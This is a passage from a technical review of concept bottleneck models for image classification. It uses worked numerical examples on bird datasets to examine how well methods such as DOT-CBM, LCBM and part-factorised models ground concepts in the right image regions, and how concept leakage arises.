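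Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving goods from suppliers to customers as cheaply as possible. Here each patch i has an amount θ_i to send and each concept j must receive an amount γ_j, with both sets of amounts adding up to 1. The plan Q, whose entry q_ij is the amount that patch i sends to concept j, minimises:

sum over i and j of q_ij × d_ij − ε × H(Q)

H(Q) is the entropy of the plan, which is higher when the amounts are more spread out, and ε controls how spread out the plan is. A standard algorithm finds the plan by repeatedly rescaling its rows and columns until they have the required sums.

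Take two patches and two concepts, with these costs:

| | "Red wing" (receives 0.5) | "Black crown" (receives 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Wing patch (sends 0.5) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Crown patch (sends 0.5) | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Taken alone, "red wing" is a slightly better match for the crown (0.3) than for the wing (0.4). But let t be the amount that the wing patch sends to "red wing". The row and column sums fix the other three amounts, and the total cost is:

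0.4t + 0.8(0.5 − t) + 0.3(0.5 − t) + 0.1t = 0.55 − 0.6t

The cheapest plan therefore has t = 0.5, which sends the whole wing patch to "red wing" and the whole crown patch to "black crown". Because "black crown" has a much better claim to the crown, "red wing" has to settle for the wing. With ε = 0.1, the entropy term softens the plan a little:

| | "Red wing" | "Black crown" |
|---|---|---|
| Wing patch | 0.476 | 0.024 |
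| Crown patch | 0.024 | 0.476 |

This competition improves on scoring each concept separately, but every concept must receive its full amount, even if it isn't in the picture. Suppose a branch hides the wing, so the wing patch becomes a branch patch with a cost of 0.9 for both concepts. The total cost is then 0.6 − 0.2t, where t is the amount moved from the branch to "red wing", so the lowest-cost plan matches "red wing" to the branch.

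Xie and colleagues discourage matches with the background by letting patches that stand out as foreground send more. If the branch can send only 0.1 and the crown 0.9, "red wing" has to take at least 0.4 of its 0.5 from the crown. Because the wing is hidden, the concept is now matched mostly to the wrong part of the bird.

(The paper's formula for the concept score is hard to make sense of. It takes the smallest product q_ij × d_ij over all patches and outputs σ(1 − that product). In the example with the visible wing, the products for "red wing" are 0.476 × 0.4 ≈ 0.19 at the wing and 0.024 × 0.3 ≈ 0.007 at the crown, so the score would come from the patch that contributes almost nothing. With 324 patches, the smallest product could never exceed 2/324, and every concept in every photograph would score 0.73. No training could fit yes/no labels that way, so the printed formula probably leaves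 out a step.)

In DOT-CBM, location affects what the network reads because the plan weights the patches. But no label specifies the correct patch for each concept, and Ramachandram points out that any concept can still draw on any patch. Each patch's features also already contain information from the rest of the photograph, because DINOv2 is a transformer.

Xie and colleagues turned the maps into boxes and counted how often a box had an overlap of at least half with the annotated part. On CUB, DOT-CBM's average precision was 53.5%, compared with 45.2% for the best earlier model and 27.0% for a standard CBM. As in the comparison by Huang and colleagues, DOT-CBM was scored on its own maps, while the older models were scored on Grad-CAM maps.

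Tests of the components avoid some of this problem. They measure the average overlap between the predicted and annotated parts. On CUB, the overlap was 0.41 with a simple product of patch and concept features, 0.49 with optimal transport, 0.61 after adding the unequal amounts, and 0.66 after adding two losses that push different patches and different concepts apart. A version with only these two losses is reported to reach 0.58, but that row may not be a version of DOT-CBM at all, because its accuracies on all four classification datasets match those of an earlier model, CoopCBM, to the second decimal.

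In another experiment, each species had its own background colour in 80% of training photographs but only 30% of test photographs. DOT-CBM classified 49.7% of these test photographs correctly, compared with 39.4% for the best earlier model. Without the unequal amounts, DOT-CBM's accuracy fell to 36.9%, so its whole advantage came from them. The experiment shows that distinguishing the bird from its background helps, but it provides little evidence about distinguishing the wing from the crown.

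### Prototypes and a localisation loss

*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces LCBM, which changes the backbone. It uses GPT-4o to help generate concepts that combine an attribute with a part, such as "black beak". Like Huang and colleagues' network, LCBM learns prototypes, but only one for each concept.

The locations come from CLIP, as in SALF-CBM, but CLIP receives small crops (56 pixels wide for birds) instead of whole photographs with a circle drawn on them. For each crop, the method keeps the seven concepts with the highest CLIP scores, then narrows these to the three whose prototypes are most similar to the backbone's features at that position. This produces a target map for each concept. The method learns the prototypes through a separate classification task.

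The localisation loss compares the target map with a map of how much each position contributes to the concept score. The model averages its features across positions and then applies a linear layer, so these contributions add up exactly to the score, apart from any constant term. The contribution map therefore describes the calculation exactly from the last feature map onwards, which avoids one weakness of training saliency maps.

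However, the loss doesn't change when the same amount is added at every position, because it first uses the softmax function to convert both maps to positive shares that add up to 1. Suppose the wing's position contributes 1 to the "red wing" score and three other positions contribute 0, so all of the score comes from the wing. If 0.5 is added at each position, the loss stays the same, but half of the score (1.5 out of 3) now comes from the other three positions.

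The total loss is also unusual because it has no term for whether a concept is present. It is the sum of the label loss, the localisation loss and the loss of the separate classification task, so the concept names get their meaning only through the CLIP scores of the crops. The results suggest that this works reasonably well. Jeon and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the concepts that contributed most to each prediction on CUB were visible in the photograph. It classified 76.6% of these concepts as present for LCBM, compared with 68.2% for VLG-CBM and 44.7% for the label-free CBM.

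They also checked whether the most active area of each concept's Grad-CAM map included the annotated part. On CUB it did so in 72.4% of cases for LCBM, 65.3% for the label-free CBM and 53.8% for VLG-CBM. LCBM has an advantage on this test because its localisation loss trains almost the same map that Grad-CAM computes. The other two models don't have this advantage, and VLG-CBM, whose labels came from boxes, did worse than the label-free CBM. On photographs of cars, the figures were 38.3% for the label-free CBM and 20.9% for VLG-CBM. This would be expected if using boxes only to produce labels doesn't teach a network which part of the image to use. The link between VLG-CBM's labels and the species may also contribute.

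### Deleting the part

Jeon and colleagues' deletion test sets all the pixels inside the annotated box to zero and measures how much of the concept's score remains. It uses only concepts that GPT-4o had judged to be present, and it doesn't rely on saliency maps.

| Share of the concept score that remained | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM | LCBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 87.2% | 90.4% | 79.3% |
| Animals from ImageNet | 93.6% | 98.7% | 88.4% |
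| Skin conditions | 80.9% | 88.7% | 65.8% |

Label-free concept scores kept most of their value without the evidence for them. LCBM's scores fell further on every dataset, but still kept almost four fifths of their value on CUB.

These percentages make the models look somewhat worse than they are, because the scores have passed through the logistic function, which flattens large values. If the evidence for a concept halves from 4 to 2, the score falls only from 0.98 to 0.88, a drop of about 10%. The average drops that Jeon and colleagues report imply that scores on CUB started at about 0.85 to 0.90. Undoing the logistic function for these averages suggests that deletion removed roughly 40% of the evidence in the label-free CBM, 33% in VLG-CBM and 58% in LCBM. These estimates are rough, because averages don't convert exactly, but the ranking is the same.

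The deletion test also lacks a comparison that Raman and colleagues included, in which they hid an unrelated region. Without it, a model that reacts strongly to any black rectangle would do well on the test without being grounded. LCBM probably depends more on the right part than the other two, since the deletion test and the maps agree, but the experiment doesn't rule out that it just reacts more strongly to black rectangles.

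CLIP limits how precisely LCBM can locate concepts. On CUB, LCBM's active areas covered 48–51% of the annotated part's box with crops 56 pixels wide, but about 43–44% with crops 32 pixels wide. Jeon and colleagues attribute the drop to CLIP's difficulty in recognising a part from such a small crop, and add that CLIP wasn't designed to identify fine details.

### Concepts that could have any name

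All of these methods assume that a concept's score is related to the concept's name. Two papers from 2026 question this assumption for label-free and post-hoc CBMs in general.

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) built some CBMs for 100 ImageNet categories with random strings of letters as concepts, and others with terms from Roman law. Both kinds reached more than 85% accuracy. A photograph of an animal has no concept region for "jurisprudentes", so a model can evidently classify well with concepts that can't be grounded.

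Tapli and colleagues blame what they call the linearity problem. If z is the backbone's feature vector, a linear concept layer computes W_c z and a linear label predictor computes W_f W_c z. The product W_f W_c is a single matrix, so the model is equivalent to a linear classifier on z. This argument requires at least as many independent concept scores as features, so that the label predictor can undo the concept layer completely, whatever the concepts are called. With fewer, the concept layer discards some information.

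Srivastava and colleagues had already calculated how much. Suppose the backbone has d features and the concept layer consists of k random combinations of them. For any linear classifier with weights w on the original features, the best linear classifier on the random combinations has an average squared error of at most:

λ_max × (1 − k/d) × |w|²

Here λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction. With 512 features, 128 random "concepts" reduce the bound by a quarter, and 512 reduce it to zero. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that fewer can be enough, because m random combinations can recover the features exactly if the features only vary in m directions. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, CBMs with meaningful concepts did only slightly better than random layers of the same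 size.

Srivastava and colleagues suggest limiting the number of concepts that each class can use. With an average of five concepts per species and CLIP's image network as the backbone, accuracy on CUB was 25.4% for random concepts, 31.4% for the label-free CBM and 60.4% for VLG-CBM. The limit is less effective with a backbone already trained to recognise the bird species, where random concepts reached 68.9%, compared with 53.5% for the label-free CBM and 75.8% for VLG-CBM.

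Tapli and colleagues propose a concept predictor with two layers and a nonlinear step between them, so that the matrices no longer merge into one. They also measure how sharply CLIP's scores single out a few concepts for each image, which lets developers reject an irrelevant concept list before training. Neither addresses where in the image a concept is read from, so a nonlinear predictor can still infer "red wing" from the crown, as the CBMs in the early bird studies did.

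A "red crest" score might follow red crests closely even if a random string would have served the label predictor just as well, so high accuracy with meaningless names doesn't prove that meaningful names are wrong. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore checked the concept scores themselves, on generated images of single objects with a known shape, colour and texture. They also replaced the trained label predictor with the true rule that links concepts to classes, because that rule can't adapt to badly learned concepts.

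| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained predictor | Class accuracy, true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels on very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels, 25% randomly wrong | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained predictor hid all of these failures. The second row represents a post-hoc CBM that learns its concepts from a separate dataset. That model was 98% accurate on the images it learned from, but much of that accuracy didn't carry over to the task.

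The concepts in the last row could be 85% accurate even though class accuracy was near chance, which is about 3%. If the 36 classes are combinations of one shape, one colour and one texture, there must be at least ten concepts, only three of which are present in any image. Always answering "absent" would then be at least 70% accurate but useless for classification. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that Grounding DINO often failed to detect concepts that were present. They attribute this to the images, plain shapes on a white background, which look nothing like the photographs it was trained on. The result shows the risk of using a detector outside its usual domain, but it is a poor estimate of how accurate VLG-CBM's concepts would be on birds.

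Their explanation for the third row matters more for grounding. Random errors in a quarter of the labels did little harm, while the vision-language models' errors did a lot. In their analysis, the harm depends on the average, over all images, of the label error multiplied by each backbone feature:

average of (given label − true label) × feature

Suppose 50 of 100 photographs show water, and a "water" feature is 1 in those and 0 in the rest. If the labelling model wrongly reports a boat in 20 of the water photographs, the label error multiplied by the feature averages 20/100 = 0.2, and training pushes the "boat" score towards using water. If it instead wrongly reports a boat in ten water photographs and misses a boat in ten others, the errors cancel and the average is 0.

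A location from the same labelling model wouldn't correct this kind of error. If a detector draws a box around the water and labels it "boat", a localisation loss will train the network to read "boat" from the water.

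## Networks that restrict what each concept can read

A location loss penalizes a concept for using the wrong part of a picture but doesn't prevent it. In the earlier formula for "red wing", p = σ(a·w + b·h), a penalty on the crown pushes b towards zero, but b can still grow if using the crown lowers the rest of the loss by more than it raises the penalty. A designer could instead delete b·h from the formula. The score then couldn't depend on the crown, even in new photographs, whatever the training data.

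This is harder in a deep network, because its features aren't labeled "wing" or "crown". Someone has to decide which features belong to the wing and then make sure they contain no information about the crown. Most designs from 2025 and 2026 do only one of these.

### One token for each body part

Ramachandram's part-factorised CBM assigns features to named parts. It processes a photograph in five steps:

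1. DINOv3, a transformer that learned from unlabelled images, divides the photograph into a grid of 32 × 32 patches and outputs a vector of 768 numbers for each. Its weights stay fixed.
2. A small network, the foreground gate, gives each patch a value g between 0 and 1 for whether it lies on the bird.
3. Twelve learned vectors called part queries, one for each body part, score every patch. CUB's 15 annotated parts become 12 because the left and right eyes, legs and wings are merged. For each query, the model averages the patches, weighted by their scores, into a single vector called the part's token.
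4. A fixed table assigns each concept to one token. The 39 wing attributes, for example, read only the wing token, and the 19 size and shape attributes read a separate token that can draw on the whole bird.
5. A linear layer predicts the species from the 312 concept probabilities.

The score of patch n for part p is:

score = (Q_p · K_n)/√d + ln(g_n + ε) − |Φ_n − μ_p|²/(2σ_p²)

The first term measures how well the patch matches the query. Q_p is the part's query, K_n is a vector computed from the patch, and both have d = 384 entries. The second term lowers the score of patches that the gate marks as background, and the tiny constant ε avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The last term is a Gaussian position prior, which lowers the score of patches far from where the part usually is. Φ_n is the patch's position on the grid. The prior's center μ_p starts at the part's average position in annotated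 training images, its width σ_p starts at five patches, and training adjusts both. Softmax then turns the scores into weights.

Take "black wing", and suppose the photograph has only three patches, with these made-up values for the wing query:

| Patch | Match with query | Gate g | Distance from μ | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing | 2.0 | 0.95 | 2 | 1.87 | 91.5% |
| Crown | 1.5 | 0.95 | 10 | −0.55 | 8.1% |
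| Branch | 1.0 | 0.02 | 6 | −3.63 | 0.4% |

About 92% of the wing token therefore comes from the wing. The "black wing" score is a linear function of this token passed through the logistic function, and "brown wing" uses the same token with different weights. Changing the crown token doesn't affect either score. But the crown patch still contributes 8% of the wing token, because softmax never gives a patch a weight of exactly zero. The table in step 4 controls which token a concept reads, and the query controls which patches go into that token.

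An alignment loss connects the two by measuring the distance between the average position of a part's attention and the part's true position. It covers only visible parts in photographs with annotated part positions.

### What 27 photographs changed

Ramachandram varied how many training photographs contributed to the alignment loss. Pointing accuracy is the share of cases in which the patch with the most attention lies within one patch of the annotated part. At most nine of the 1,024 patches count as correct, so if a bird fills a fifth of the picture, choosing a random patch on it would be correct about 4% of the time.

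| Photographs with part positions | Pointing accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 86.4% |
| 27 | 52.8% | 88.5% |
| 54 | 60.1% | 88.7% |
| 539 | 67.0% | 88.8% |
| 5,394 (all) | 70.4% | 88.9% |

Training with annotated positions for 27 photographs, or 0.5% of the training set, gave three quarters of the pointing accuracy achieved by annotating the whole set. According to the abstract, species accuracy with no annotated positions stays within a point of a fully supervised model's, but the gap in the table is 2.5 points.

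The first row shows that the fixed table alone doesn't make concepts read from the right part of the image. Every wing concept there read only the wing token, but that token mostly didn't come from the wing. In one photograph of a sparrow, the wing query spread its attention over most of the body, and the tail and belly queries drifted towards the head. Training needed a location loss to make the wing token correspond to the wing.

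Ramachandram's explanation is that the concept loss stays the same if the queries swap parts, so training doesn't push one toward the beak and another toward the tail. This explanation is incomplete, because the fixed table ties the wing query to the wing labels. A wing query that attends to the head would predict wing colour less well if the head were a poor guide to it. But the average concept AUC was 73.3% without the alignment loss and 75.7% with it, so reading from the wrong place evidently lowered AUC only slightly.

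Ramachandram also used the workers' judgements for each photograph instead of the usual class-level labels, and gave the least certain judgements no weight. This is close to the repair that CUB's certainty scores make possible. On this dataset, better labels alone didn't put the attention in the right place.

Automatic part positions were a poor substitute for human-annotated ones. Ramachandram grouped similar DINOv3 patches into pseudo-parts and used a small annotated set to match them to named parts. Pointing accuracy was only 10.8%, or 21.4% with a tighter gate, partly because some pseudo-parts covered branches and fences.

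The results also confirm a weakness of losses that compare only centres. In a version without the position prior, the centre of attention was on average 1.07 patches from the annotated part, but the most attended patch was within one patch of it in only 36.4% of cases. Adding the prior raised this to 52.2%, and replacing the bounding boxes with an automatic estimate of the bird's outline raised it to 70.4%. Ramachandram credits the last gain to the cleaner outline. However, the versions with boxes also cropped the photograph to the bird, so each patch covered a smaller part of the bird and the one-patch limit was stricter.

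### Good attention and more leakage

Ramachandram also compared joint and sequential training, using the alignment loss in both. Each model first trained for ten passes through the data without the label loss. Joint training then continued with all the losses for another 90 passes, while sequential training froze the concept predictor and fitted only the label predictor.

| | Joint, 312 concepts | Sequential, 312 concepts | Joint, 112 concepts | Sequential, 112 concepts |
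|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 89.0% | 77.1% | 82.8% | 69.7% |
| Pointing accuracy | 70.8% | 64.2% | 70.4% | 64.1% |
| Concept AUC | 0.757 | 0.779 | 0.797 | 0.827 |
| Calibration error | 0.221 | 0.020 | 0.213 | 0.041 |
| Mutual information with the species | 0.660 | 0.321 | 0.716 | 0.639 |

Calibration error measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from the observed frequencies. The joint model's probabilities were off by about 22 percentage points on average, so a prediction of 0.9 for "black wing" doesn't mean that nine in ten birds with that prediction have black wings.

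A true concept also carries information about the species, so mutual information alone doesn't show leakage. But the true labels were the same for both models, so the extra information in the joint model's 312 scores must come from how it encodes the concepts. Replacing half of the concept values at random nearly destroyed the sequential model's accuracy and barely affected the joint model's. Ramachandram concludes that the joint model encodes hidden information about the species in the exact size of its scores. With 112 concepts, though, the mutual information differed much less between the models while the gap in species accuracy was slightly larger, so mutual information doesn't capture everything that the label predictor uses.

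Sequential training reduces leakage but does not rule it out. The digit model of Mahinpei and colleagues was trained sequentially and still leaked, so Ramachandram's claim that the sequential label predictor can use only what the named concepts express is too strong.

The joint model had better pointing accuracy than the sequential model but also more leakage, which is another reason to treat the two as separate properties. The difference in pointing accuracy could be due entirely to training length, since the joint model's attention was trained for a hundred passes and the sequential model's for ten, so we can't conclude that the label loss improves grounding.

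The attention maps can still help users interpret errors. For a Lazuli bunting, the joint model predicted with probability 1.00 that the forehead, back, throat, nape and crown were blue, but every one of these predictions contradicted CUB's labels. The attention was on the bird's blue plumage each time, so the mismatch probably comes from the dataset's colour vocabulary or the annotator's choice of colour.

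### Tokens that have already seen the whole bird

Even if the wing query put all its attention on wing patches, the "black wing" score could still depend on the crown, because DINOv3, like the DINOv2 network in DOT-CBM, mixes information between patches in every layer. By the time the wing query reads the wing patches, their vectors may also describe the head, the species and the background.

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) measured how much information about a whole image one patch's vector can contain. They trained a linear classifier to predict the bird species in CUB images from a single random patch vector, taken from the largest version of DINOv2, DINOv3's predecessor. Accuracy was 18.6% when the vector came from an ordinary patch and 84.9% when it came from one of the about 2% of patches with unusually large vectors, compared with 0.5% for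 guessing. These outliers tended to appear in plain background areas, and the network seemed to use them to store information about the whole image.

The 84.9% figure probably doesn't apply to Ramachandram's model. The outliers occurred only in the three largest of the six network sizes tested, and Ramachandram uses a smaller one. They also disappeared when Darcet and colleagues gave the network spare vectors, called registers, to store such information in. The 18.6% figure is more relevant. It suggests that an ordinary patch vector contains more than the contents of its patch, although a close-up of feathers sometimes identifies a bird on its own.

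The way such networks are trained makes this likely. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are trained partly by hiding patches from one copy of the network and training it to predict the features that another copy computes for those patches. The network is therefore trained to infer a hidden wing from the visible parts of the bird. Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, trained networks with and without this step. In a network of the size Ramachandram uses, adding the step made patches harder to match between a crop and the full picture. For instance, vectors for a window became similar to those for the rest of the building. But a linear model could recover the colour and texture of a patch about as well as without the step.

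That is mildly good news for a wing-colour concept, because the wing's own colour is still there to read. Nothing in the architecture makes the concept use it in preference to what the vector contains about the rest of the bird, however. (Weng and colleagues trained their own networks on ImageNet, so the released DINOv3 may behave differently.)

*DINOv3* (2025) reports that patch features became less consistent during training and introduces a loss called Gram anchoring to repair this. The loss pushes the similarity between each pair of patches in an image back towards its value in an earlier version of the network. This is a partial remedy for blurred patches, because it preserves which patches resemble each other but still lets them exchange information.

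Pointing accuracy can't detect the problem, because it only measures which patch the query attends to. Testing whether the score depends on the crown's pixels would require changing the crown in the photograph and running DINOv3 again. Ramachandram doesn't report such a test.

### Hiding the pixels first

The alternative is to remove the unwanted pixels before the network can mix them with the rest of the image. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025) call this early masking in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*. They compared it with late masking, which hides positions in the network's final features, by training models without a concept layer on CUB and testing them on the same kinds of bird with unusual backgrounds.

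| Model | Ordinary CUB | Changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 with fixed weights, no mask | 89.2% | 76.6% |
| Late masking, supervised outline of the bird | 90.7% | 74.8% |
| PDiscoFormer, late masking with eight learned parts | 88.8% | 76.8% |
| Early masking, supervised outline of the bird | 91.4% | 88.8% |
| iFAM, early masking with eight learned parts | 90.4% | 86.2% |

Late masking did no better than no masking on photographs with changed backgrounds, even when the model had a supervised outline of the bird, because information from the background had already reached the bird's patches. *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* (2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, also found that early masking consistently beat no masking on such photographs.

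Ramachandram's foreground gate is a form of late masking, and he describes PDiscoFormer as the model closest to his in architecture. His model would therefore probably also perform poorly when backgrounds are changed, although nobody seems to have published a test of this.

Aniraj and colleagues enforce the mask in iFAM with two networks. The first takes the whole photograph and predicts which patches belong to the object. The second processes only those patches, and the rest are hidden. In every layer, the model adds −∞ to each attention score that involves a hidden patch, and softmax turns −∞ into a weight of exactly zero, so the hidden patches cannot influence the others.

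The guarantee covers only the second network. The first can still use the background to choose the patches, and in principle the shape of its selection could reveal the class. Training therefore includes losses that push the selection towards coherent object parts. A version trained without these losses had 80.2% accuracy on images with changed backgrounds.

This separates the bird from the branch, but not the wing from the crown, because iFAM merges all its parts into one mask before the second network receives them. A network would have to process each of Ramachandram's twelve parts on its own to separate them in the same way. BagNet, which Saralajew and colleagues use, instead computes each feature from a small square of pixels. This limits how much of the picture a feature can depend on, but doesn't determine which square a wing concept uses.

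### Checking a concept by its prototypes

A concept model can apply early masking to each part of an image separately. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) uses a segmentation network to cut an image into parts. For photographs of celebrities, the parts are the skin, hair, lips and nose. Before the model processes a part, it blacks out the rest of the image, so the hair's concepts can't depend on the pixels of the nose.

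It then compares the part with a set of learned prototypes, 120 of them for the faces. Each prototype has a picture and a list of concept probabilities. If q_j is the weight of prototype j, which grows with its similarity to the part, and π_j is the probability it gives a concept, then:

concept probability = sum over j of q_j × π_j

Suppose the model gives a patch of hair a weight of 0.9 for a blond prototype and 0.1 for a dark one. The blond prototype gives "blond hair" a probability of 0.98, and the dark one gives it 0.02. The combined probability is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.02 ≈ 0.88. The model rounds this to "yes" and passes only yes/no values to the label predictor.

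A person can check the model by comparing each picture in the table of prototypes with its concepts. For example, one row shows hair with the concepts "bangs", "blond hair" and "wavy hair". If the concepts don't fit the picture, the person can correct the list or delete the prototype. Correcting a row changes every later prediction that uses it, whereas a saliency map explains one prediction at a time.

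Two features of the training ensure that each picture accurately represents its prototype. Halfway through, the method replaces each learned prototype with the most similar real image part from the training set. The model also computes each prototype's vector from its picture, so the vector can't contain information that the picture lacks.

Colamonaco and colleagues tested the repairs on pairs of coloured handwritten digits. In the training data, they deliberately mislabelled 30% of the 3s as "1" and 30% of the 4s as "8", so some prototypes showed one digit but were labelled as another. Deleting the mislabelled prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their labels raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%.

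On the face images, the prototypes reduced concept accuracy from 81.3% for a standard CBM to 78.5%, and label accuracy from 84.0% to 83.0%.

The table doesn't show everything about a concept, because a neural network computes how similar a part is to a prototype. If all the blond prototypes also had long hair, the similarity could depend on length instead of colour. Every row would still look correct, so a person checking the table couldn't tell. Masking limits the evidence to the hair, but it doesn't control which property of the hair the network uses.

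### Birds without a segmenter

On CUB, Colamonaco and colleagues used no segmenter and treated the whole photograph as one part. No pixels were hidden, so the guarantee about hidden pixels had no effect. The model received feature vectors instead of the photographs. These came from a ResNet18, an ordinary image network that the researchers had first trained to predict both the species and the concepts.

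The model had 350 prototypes for 200 species. If the concept labels were class-level, as they usually are on this dataset, the model could store the lookup table described at the start using one prototype per species. A row might then show a whole crow next to "black wing", "black crown" and the species' other concepts. A person could confirm that the crow has all of these, but couldn't tell whether the model had used the wing to predict "black wing".

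We can't tell from the accuracies whether this happened. The prototype model classified 63.4% of the birds correctly and had a concept accuracy of 90.0%, almost the same as the standard CBM's 63.6% and 89.9%. But a result on interventions fits the suspicion. In this model, correcting one concept can also rule out every prototype that is inconsistent with the correction, which changes other concepts at the same time. This helped especially on CUB, as one would expect if a prototype stands for a species and each correction narrows down the possible species. Colamonaco and colleagues attribute the benefit to the strong correlations between CUB's concepts, which is nearly the same explanation.

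### Segments and slots

Pretrained models can supply segments for birds. Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, use CLIP to choose concepts that suit a photograph, Grounding DINO to draw boxes around them and the Segment Anything Model to turn the boxes into outlines. Their model, SEG-MIL-CBM, encodes each cut-out segment separately and scores every concept on every segment. The score for class y is:

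class score = sum over segments i of α_iy × g_iy

Here g_iy is a linear function of segment i's concept scores, apart from an optional adjustment for the segment's size, and α_iy is the segment's weight for that class. A user can therefore see exactly how much each segment contributed to the prediction.

On Waterbirds, where most waterbirds in the training images appear over water and most land birds over land, SEG-MIL-CBM was 72.0% accurate on the hardest combination of bird and background. The next-best CBM reached 65.1%. iFAM reached 97.0%, but it used a stronger backbone and didn't have to predict concepts.

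The restriction applies to segments rather than named concepts, so a segment showing only the head still gets a "red wing" score, and the model has no fixed table that prevents it from using that score. The original photograph also influences which segments exist, since CLIP uses all of it to choose the concepts to look for. Some information about the class can also reach the label without passing through any concept, because the weights α_iy depend on the segment's features instead of its concept scores, and each class has its own weights. Eisenberg and colleagues also describe a version that computes the weights from the concept scores, which would reduce this bypass.

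For scenes with several objects, *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning for Robust Two stage Object centric visual reasoning* (2026) describes a network that finds the objects itself. It uses slot attention, in which a small number of vectors, called slots, compete to represent different parts of the image. The network divides each slot's representation into blocks, one per concept, and gives each block its own small predictor, so the "colour" predictor can't read the "shape" block.

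An extra loss discourages unwanted correlations in the representation, and training gives larger blocks to the concepts that are hardest to learn. But the shape and colour blocks come from the same slot, so information about shape can still enter the colour block. The slots come from feature maps of the whole image, where a feature at one object's position may already depend on neighbouring objects.

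## The case for accepting evidence from elsewhere

All of these designs are meant to stop the model from using the rest of the picture to predict a concept, on the assumption that using it is a fault. Whether it is a fault depends partly on what the concept label means.

### Two readings of one label

The label "has grey legs" can mean that grey legs are visible in the photograph, or that the bird in it has grey legs. If long grass hides a grey-legged bird's legs, the label is false on the first reading and true on the second.

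CUB's labels mix the two readings. Class-level labels follow the second, and Saralajew and colleagues show a bird whose label gives its leg colour even though its legs can't be seen. The workers who labelled single photographs could mark an attribute as not observable, which suggests the first reading. But one of them marked body and tail attributes for a photograph that shows only the bird's head. Saralajew and colleagues count this as annotation noise, although the worker may have been describing the bird instead of the picture.

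Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), found slight evidence for the second reading. They gave models increasing numbers of CUB's concepts. Even after the concepts covered everything the photographs revealed about the species, adding the true values of further concepts still improved species accuracy. They explain that a bird's belly colour can determine its species even when the belly isn't visible.

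### A bird with hidden legs

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of two species. In species A, 90% of birds have a black cap and 90% have grey legs. In species B, both figures are 10%. Within each species, cap and leg colour vary independently. A photograph shows a black-capped bird whose legs are hidden by grass.

The chance that the bird belongs to species A is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9, so the chance that it has grey legs is:

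0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

A score based only on the legs would have to be the dataset average, 0.5. On the second reading, 0.82 is clearly the better answer. On the first, the answer should be 0, because no grey legs are visible.

Even on the second reading, the inference is useful only when the relevant part can't be seen. If the photograph shows yellow legs, the cap should hardly matter, but a model that learned to use the cap alone still outputs 0.82. In the masking tests on CUB, hiding an unrelated part had about as much effect as hiding the right one, which suggests that real models use the rest of the bird even when the right part is visible.

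The inference also fails when the mix of species changes. In a region where only species B lives, a black-capped bird has grey legs 10% of the time, but the model still scores grey legs at 0.82. A score based on the legs would remain correct whenever the legs were visible.

A less obvious problem arises in the label predictor. Suppose the model rounds 0.82 up to "yes" and passes on both "black cap" and "grey legs". A label predictor trained on true concepts treats these as two separate clues and gives species A a probability of 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or 98.8%. The photograph only justifies 90%, because both clues came from the cap. The error disappears if the model averages over both possible leg colours: 0.82 × 0.988 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.90. (The 0.5 is the probability of species A for a black-capped bird without grey legs.)

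### When the list of concepts is too short

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a model's concept representations may need leakage, meaning information that the named concepts lack. This is related to accepting evidence from elsewhere in the input, but he doesn't argue that "grey legs" should come from the head.

Espinosa Zarlenga's argument starts from incomplete concept lists. If a list of animal concepts lacks "scales", a model that uses only the listed concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles. A list is complete if I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, meaning that the input X adds almost no information about the label Y once the concepts C are known. CUB's 112 class-level concepts are complete by construction, since every species has its own combination. Most real lists are incomplete because annotation is expensive and nobody can predict every concept a future task will need. He thinks label-free lists are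 incomplete too, since models built on them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

With an incomplete list, either the missing information reaches the label predictor some other way or the model stays inaccurate. He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. They assume that the model's representation of concept i, Ĉ_i, splits into a part C̄_i that an intervention changes and a residual R_i that it leaves alone:

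- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). Together, the residuals contain everything about the label that the input shows and the named concepts miss.
- **Localization:** I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_−i), where −i means all the other concepts. Whatever concept i adds about the label is in the part that an intervention changes, so a label predictor can respond properly to a correction.

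"Localization" refers to a place in the model's representation, not in the photograph. Both conditions concern only the values the model computes, so a "grey legs" score read from the head meets them equally well if it has the same values as one read from the legs.

To encourage benign leakage, he adds a training loss that penalises label errors when every concept is set to its true value and the residuals are left unchanged. He proves that minimising this loss maximises sufficiency, provided that interventions are already localized and the label predictor is flexible enough. He doesn't prove that the loss leads to localization, but expects it to because networks tend to learn simple solutions. If training keeps writing the true value of "grey legs" into one neuron, reading it from there is simpler than encoding it again somewhere else.

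One experiment supports this expectation. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network on CUB without a concept loss, but overwrote some neurons with true concept values during training. The neurons' own outputs came to predict those concepts with an average AUC of 0.81.

### What the leaky model gains

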